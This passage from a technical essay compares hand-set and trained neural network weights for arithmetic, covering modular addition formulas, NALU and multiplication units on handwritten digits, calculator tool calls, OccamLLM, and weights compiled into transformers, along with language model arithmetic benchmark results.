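Call the three angles A, B and C. The unit squares cos A + cos B, which produces the term 2 cos A cos B = cos(A + B) + cos(A − B). The angle A + B contains n + m, so the addition comes from the square, as in the hand-set multiplier. Multiplying by the output weight cos C then gives, among other terms,

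½ cos(A + B − C) = ½ cos(2πk(n + m − q)/p),

because the phases cancel. For the right answer, this is ½ for every unit, and the N units together contribute N/2. For a wrong answer, the units cancel each other out if they cover all the frequencies equally.

The other terms keep their random phases and cancel only roughly, leaving an error that is typically about √N for N hidden units. With 388 hidden units, four times 97, the right answer gets a score of 194 and the leftover terms typically add up to around 20. The formula is therefore approximate, and a narrow network that uses it makes mistakes.

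Gromov trained on roughly half of the 9,409 pairs of numbers and obtained nearly the same weights as the formula gives. They were periodic, and for most units αₖ + βₖ − γₖ was close to 0. The trained network reached perfect accuracy at a smaller width than the formula because training could adjust the phases to make the leftover terms cancel better. Its weights were noisier, with small contributions from other frequencies.

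The weights also changed with the data. To compute n² + m² instead of n + m, the formula needs n² and m² in the first layer and no change in the second, and training on this task produced weights of that kind. For (n + m)², only the second layer has to change. The formula got about 51% of these answers right because most squares have two square roots and it uses only one, whereas the trained network's activations show both.

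On n³ + nm² + m, accuracy on new pairs never rose above 1%, even with 90% of all pairs in the training set. The same program had found the weights for addition by itself, so its failure on another task doesn't show that a programmer supplied the addition weights.

The network also learned modular multiplication, for which Gromov had no formula. The lack of a formula is evidence that the weights were learned, but only until someone finds one, and one can be found when p is prime. Every non-zero number is then a power of some fixed number, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 = 3² and 4 = 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶ = 1, which is the remainder of 8. Applying the cosine formula to the exponents, with zero as a special case, gives weights for multiplication.

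Later work found an even closer match. In *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets*, Tian (2024) constructed zero-loss solutions that use four or six hidden units for each frequency. With p = 97 there are 48 frequencies, so six units for each makes 288, while a construction that memorises every pair needs 97² = 9,409. When Tian trained networks by gradient descent with weight decay, about 95% of the solutions matched the four- and six-unit constructions. Tian also explains why weight decay favours these constructions over memorisation. For longer sums, such as four numbers modulo 11, *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) reports a looser match, with trained weights "qualitatively similar" to a formula.

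Gromov's two networks could still be told apart by their frequencies and phases. The formula gives unit k the frequency k and sets the phases at random, while training scatters the frequencies over the units and produces phases that partly depend on each other. But someone could disguise the formula's network as a trained one by shuffling the units, adjusting the phases and adding noise, so rerunning the training is more convincing than checking for these differences.

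### Why round weights prove little

Learned weights can look hand-made. Many of the first-layer weights in Primozic's final network are round numbers such as 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 because the training program rounded them. Primozic added this step after noticing that many of the learned weights were already close to round numbers. The program periodically moved those weights to the nearest round number, then continued training until the network was perfect again.

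The weights that this step did not affect are better evidence for the doubling pattern. In one unit, three successive bits have the weights 0.367, 0.730 and 1.456 in the first operand and 0.359, 0.731 and 1.458 in the second. Each weight is about twice the previous one, although none is round. When Primozic replaced the activation function with a sine, the network worked in much the same way, but the learned weights were fractions of π, so which numbers count as "round" depends on the activation function.

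Other training methods favour simple values too. Madsen and Johansen's penalty pushes weights towards −1, 0 and 1, Papazov and colleagues sharpen probabilities until they are almost 0 or 1, and minimising description length favours simple fractions because they take fewer bits to encode. Even without these methods, a linear unit that learns to add ends with weights [1, 1].

Hand-set weights need not be round numbers. The adder in *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* relies on log 10, and Gromov's formula uses random phases. If a network's weights are suspiciously tidy, one can look for a penalty or rounding step in the training program, turn it off and train again. If the pattern returns, it came from the examples and the architecture.

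### From fully set to fully learned

Most of the networks in this field are partly designed and partly learned, so it makes more sense to place them on a scale than in two categories. At one end, the examples have no influence on the weights. At the other, training finds all the weights of a general-purpose network that nobody adapted to arithmetic. Three adders show how far apart networks for almost the same task can be:

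| Network | What people determined | What training determined |
|---|---|---|
| Litzenberger's 36-parameter adder | every weight | nothing |
| Zarechnev's 57-parameter adder | formulas for the digits and positions, frozen and tied weights, the separation of digits from positions, extra carries in the examples | 57 numbers, including those that direct attention and detect carries |
| Quirke and Barez's one-layer adder | the number format, the number of heads, extra long carries in the examples | the remaining weights, and with them how the heads divide the work |

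The Domain Mixed Unit with frozen operand weights belongs near the top, because training only determines which operation it performs. Claude 3.5 Haiku belongs below the last row, because its developers built it to handle text in general and its ability to add is a by-product.

Other networks are harder to classify because they are partly learned and partly designed by hand. Liu's network learned the ratio between its columns' weights in training, but the decision that three columns were enough came from the hand-made plan. Liu concedes that the construction "might be a bit cheating".

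How much of a network was learned rather than designed by hand is a poor guide to how well it adds. Zarechnev's adder passed a test that included the longest carry chains, while Quirke and Barez's network, which is more fully learned, fails when a carry has to cross two columns. Zarechnev's network does better partly because it writes the units digit first, an order that a person chose.

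## When to train, when to set the weights, and how to combine them

Ordinary code, a + b, is the best way to add two numbers that are already in a computer's memory. If the sum has to come from a network, perhaps because the hardware runs nothing else, hand-set weights give the same answer. Training is useful when we don't know how to read the numbers from an image or a sentence, which of them to use, or which operation to perform. It can also help when the rule itself is unknown, but the rules of school arithmetic are all known.

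Many practical systems therefore mix fixed arithmetic with trained parts. The fixed arithmetic rarely causes trouble, but getting a learning signal to the trained parts is hard, and they still make mistakes after training.

### Adding handwritten digits

Trask and colleagues fed the output of an image-recognition network into their arithmetic units. The network read ten images, one after another, from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and a recurrent layer kept a running total. The training examples included only the correct total for each series, not the individual digits, so the digit reader also had to learn from the error in the total. Addition passes the full error back to every image's reading, because raising any reading by 1 raises the total by 1. One total isn't enough to identify which digit the network misread, but over many random series only the correct readings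 match all the totals.

Trask and colleagues then tested the networks on longer series:

| Recurrent layer | Single digits read correctly | Average error, 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NALU's additive path | 97.6% | 1.42 | 7.88 | 57.3 |
| Full NALU | 77.7% | 5.11 | 26.8 | 248.9 |
| LSTM | 0.0% | 14.8 | 800.8 | 8,811.6 |

The LSTM's errors are almost exactly twice those of a network that always answers 44, the average total of ten digits. The LSTM therefore seems to have learned only the average, and all the reported errors may be twice their true values, which wouldn't change the ranking of the networks.

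Even the best network was far from exact. When a series gets ten times longer, the error in the total grows about 3.2-fold if readings are too high as often as too low, because the errors partly cancel, and tenfold if the readings have a constant bias. The additive path's error grew 5.5-fold and then 7.3-fold, so its readings were probably slightly biased. The loss didn't require whole numbers, so a 3 could come out as 3.05 and raise the loss only slightly. Rounding each reading after training would remove such small biases but wouldn't correct a misread digit.

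Misread digits limit the accuracy of any adder, even an exact one. The best digit classifier in these experiments, from a related counting task, got 99.23% of single digits right. At that rate, it would read all 20 digits of two ten-digit operands correctly about 86% of the time, so a perfect adder using its output would get roughly one sum in seven wrong. With 1,000 images, the chance of reading every digit correctly is 0.04%. Raising that chance to 99% would require a classifier that misreads only one digit in 100,000.

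### Multiplying handwritten digits

Madsen and Johansen tried the same with products, training on pairs of images and testing on series of up to 20. Multiplication passes the learning signal on less evenly than addition, because the product's slope with respect to one reading is the value of the other. An image paired with a 0 therefore receives no signal, and an image paired with a 9 receives nine times as much as one paired with a 1.

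Training also produced an unwanted solution. If W = 0.1 and the reader outputs 81 for the digit 9, the NMU's factor Wx + 1 − W is 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 = 9. A reader that outputs 10d − 9 for every digit d would therefore get every product right, although neither the reader nor the unit is correct on its own. Madsen and Johansen discouraged this with a penalty on the readings that is zero when W = 1.

The multiplication unit then worked on series much longer than two images. To pass, a network had to do about as well as a baseline whose arithmetic unit was correct from the start, so misread digits counted equally against both. This tests the unit fairly, but a programmer who knows that the task is multiplication could just use the baseline.

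Reading errors distort products more than sums. If every reading is 1% too high, a sum is 1% too high, but a product of 20 readings is 22% too high. About 88% of the products of 20 random digits are 0, and misreading the only 0 in a series typically changes the answer from 0 to a number with about 12 digits.

### Letting a network choose the operation

In another experiment by Trask and colleagues, an LSTM read a short program and set the weights of a NALU at each step. The LSTM learned which operation to apply, and the NALU did the arithmetic. After training on two-digit numbers, the combination also worked on three- and four-digit numbers. Three standard recurrent networks learned to handle two-digit numbers but failed on larger ones.

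The benefit was smaller when other trained parts also handled the number. Trask and colleagues trained a simulated agent to reach a square at a specified time between 5 and 12 steps. Without an additive unit, the agent did well up to 13 steps. With one, it did well up to 19, but it never reached the square for times above 20. They suspect that the agent's LSTM, which also received the number, still did part of the numerical work.

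### What language models can do without a calculator

Language models now multiply long numbers well if they can write out the steps. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, gave ten of them 120 products and 100 sums. The prompt asked for the exact integer and offered no calculator, and the models could use up to 32,768 tokens, including their reasoning. On 31 October 2026, three leading models got every product right, even with 20-digit factors. The table shows how many of 20 problems some of the models solved at each of the greater lengths:

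| Model | Sums, 100 digits | Sums, 300 digits | Sums, 1,000 digits | Products, 10 digits | Products, 15 digits | Products, 20 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| GLM-5.3 | 11 | 4 | 0 | 20 | 16 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8 | 1 | 0 | 14 | 6 | 7 |

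Most of the open-weight models failed mainly because they ran out of tokens. The few wrong sums from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 are more worrying for anyone who needs exact answers, because they were complete and looked just like the right ones. They differed from the correct sum in 1 to 637 digits.

Most of the difference in accuracy comes from the written steps. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that models did very poorly on multiplication and division with little or no reasoning, while reasoning models used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for a single calculation. It proposes encoding each number as a single token that contains its floating-point bits. With this encoding, small models learned basic arithmetic almost perfectly. Only the encoding is set by hand, and ordinary gradient descent has to find the algorithm.

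### Calculators beside and inside the model

A tool call is the simplest way to add fixed arithmetic. The model writes an expression or a piece of code, a separate program runs it, and the result goes back into the text. The gradient can't pass through the program, but the model can learn the right call from training examples. In *Calc-X and Calcformers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues assembled more than 300,000 such examples. In GitHub Next's *GPT-4 with Calc*, GPT-4 writes the calculation as code and Python evaluates it. GitHub Next built it partly because a model had described a 2% rise as larger, in relative terms, than a 28% rise.

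Dugan, Jimenez Beneto and colleagues (2024) connected the calculator more directly to the model in *OccamLLM*. They left the weights of Llama 3 8B, a mid-sized language model, unchanged and trained two small added components that receive its internal signals. One selects among ten fixed operations, such as addition, division and sine. The other determines whether the next output comes from Llama or the calculator. Ordinary code extracts the most recent numbers from the text.

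No gradient passes through the arithmetic here either. During training, the program samples operations f and checks which of them give the right answer. With R(f) = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

−Σ R(f) log p(f) / Σ R(f),

where p(f) is the probability of choosing f. Lowering this loss makes the successful operations more likely. A single example can be ambiguous, since 2 + 2, 2 × 2 and 2² all equal 4, but other examples separate the operations. This probably explains why the choice was easier to learn than NALU's gate, which cuts off the signal to the path it closes. The switch learned from examples with a label for every token.

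The system solved all 9,000 test problems, which included adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing seven-digit numbers. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, got none of the seven-digit multiplications right on its own. With a code interpreter, it solved 99.8% of a smaller sample but needed an average of more than 54 tokens per answer, while the system's built-in calculator answered in the first step.

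Outside these single calculations, the weak point was the connection to Llama. Llama often wrote expressions such as 3 + 5 + 7, but the basic version could perform only one operation at a time, so Dugan and colleagues trained the switch to leave those expressions to Llama. Fractions and percentages sometimes triggered the calculator by mistake, and Llama sometimes added extra digits to a correct result. A larger version handled up to three operations in one step. Its accuracy was 99.9% with one operation, 98.2% with two and 96.1% with three. The arithmetic was the same in each case, so the additional errors must have come mostly from choosing the wrong expression.

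*IGC* (2025) describes a calculator module that runs inside Llama on the graphics processor. It answers in a single pass without extra tokens. The method keeps the calculator fixed and fine-tunes Llama to use it. The fine-tuned model beat all others on a standard arithmetic benchmark, including some almost a hundred times larger.

### Compiling programs into weights

A compiler can also write the arithmetic into a transformer's weights. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey, traces this work back to RASP, a programming language from 2021 whose basic operations correspond to those of a transformer. In 2023, Lindner and colleagues published Tracr, which translates RASP programs into weights. The compiler sets every weight, so the network needs no gradients. Researchers have mainly used Tracr to test methods for interpreting networks, because they know in advance what each compiled network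 computes.

Later compilers target whole computers. *Loom* (2026) uses the same weights for every program and stores the program in the network's state. It also describes an interpreter by Tzamos that runs WebAssembly, a common low-level program format, in a transformer with only seven layers. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* comes with code that compiles simple abstract machines into transformers and was checked on randomly generated machines.

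A compiled calculator still needs the same checks as any hand-set network. The model card for FriendliAI's *torchwright calculator advanced max digits 12* lists the correct 24-digit answer to 999,999,999,999 × 999,999,999,999. The publishing program compares examples like this, and some others at the size limits, with Python's results. According to the card, this is a quick functional test, not an exhaustive one.

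Compilation can also include learned parts. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) builds on a compiler that had put a processor into the weights of Qwen3.5-4B. It first trains a small network by gradient descent under the larger model's numerical limits, then copies that network's calculations exactly into additional layers. Each unit has a limited number of non-zero inputs so that its sums stay exact in the larger model's number format. The compiled network's output reaches the larger model as ordinary tokens.

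Language models can write a network's weights. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), leading models received the description and source code of a game and wrote the weights of a network to play it. One network used only 815 of its 20,486 weights, many of them so large that its units acted as on-off switches. The same models wrote ordinary programs for the game, and every program scored higher than the networks. So even when an AI model does the tedious work of setting weights, code is still the better choice unless something requires a network.

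### A learned step inside a fixed program

Mohsenvand's own system uses a network trained to do a single step, and code does the rest. The code lays out a calculation on a grid and gives a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, an image of three cells, such as two digits and a carry. In a multiplication, for example, the model outputs the digit to write, the new carry and the next operation. The code writes these down and moves to the next step, and nothing else passes between steps.

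The digits always have the same printed shape, so only 2,446 different views can occur, whereas no such list exists for handwriting. Before training, the model got 12 of the views right. Mohsenvand trained about ten million additional weights, called an adapter, on the correct output for every view, then checked the model's output for each view on the laptop that runs it. A computer-checked proof shows that a model that passes this check takes the right step every time, for numbers of any length, if the surrounding code works correctly. In the check, the correct output scored at least 3.02 higher than any other, so the answers stay the same as long as rounding changes each score by less than 1.51. The system solved all 220 problems that Mohsenvand gave to the other models.

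The guarantee depends on each step having a small view. Mohsenvand also proves that if each step can read earlier steps, as it can when a model reasons in text, no finite set of tests is enough in general.

The correct outputs came from tables that a program could simply look up, so training didn't discover any arithmetic here. It put those tables into a model that can also handle language, but an early adapter lowered the model's accuracy at following instructions by 16.4 percentage points. Multiplying the adapter's contribution by 0 restores the original model exactly. Mohsenvand also trained a version that starts calculations by itself during a conversation. It recognised 98.9% of the occasions that needed a calculation, but wrote the wrong calculation for about 7% of word problems. On new school problems it scored 5.8 points below the original model. The method is also slow, with a median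 of seven seconds to divide to ten decimal places.

### Built-in unit or tool call

Curry argues that arithmetic layers inside language models would avoid external calls, save tokens and make the calculations easier to inspect. Dugan and colleagues add that running code written by a model is a security risk, and that fine-tuning a model to use tools can damage its other abilities. Their results support the claim about saving tokens, and Mohsenvand's early adapter shows that fine-tuning can do serious damage.

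The other arguments for a built-in calculator over a tool are weaker. A tool that accepts only arithmetic expressions is no more dangerous than a built-in calculator. Dugan and colleagues rate tool use as interpretable too, since anyone can read the call. A model can also learn the format of a call from its prompt, without changing its weights.

Built-in units are also hard to train. Madsen and Johansen's gates were almost random, and Curry needed to freeze the operand weights. Curry leaves testing inside a language model to future work. OccamLLM avoids these problems, but it works much like a tool call. The model selects an operation, fixed code finds the numbers and calculates, and the result goes back into the text.

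For a language model, then, a tool call is usually better, unless each token is expensive or the system can't run other programs. A unit that passes gradients is more useful when the training data contain only final answers, as with the sums of handwritten digits. A tool call would cut off the gradient to the digit reader and leave only slower methods based on trial and reward. If the operation is known, the programmer should fix the unit's weights and train only the reader. If it is one of four operations, the programmer can avoid the gate by training four readers, each with a different fixed operation, and keeping the one that does best on new examples.
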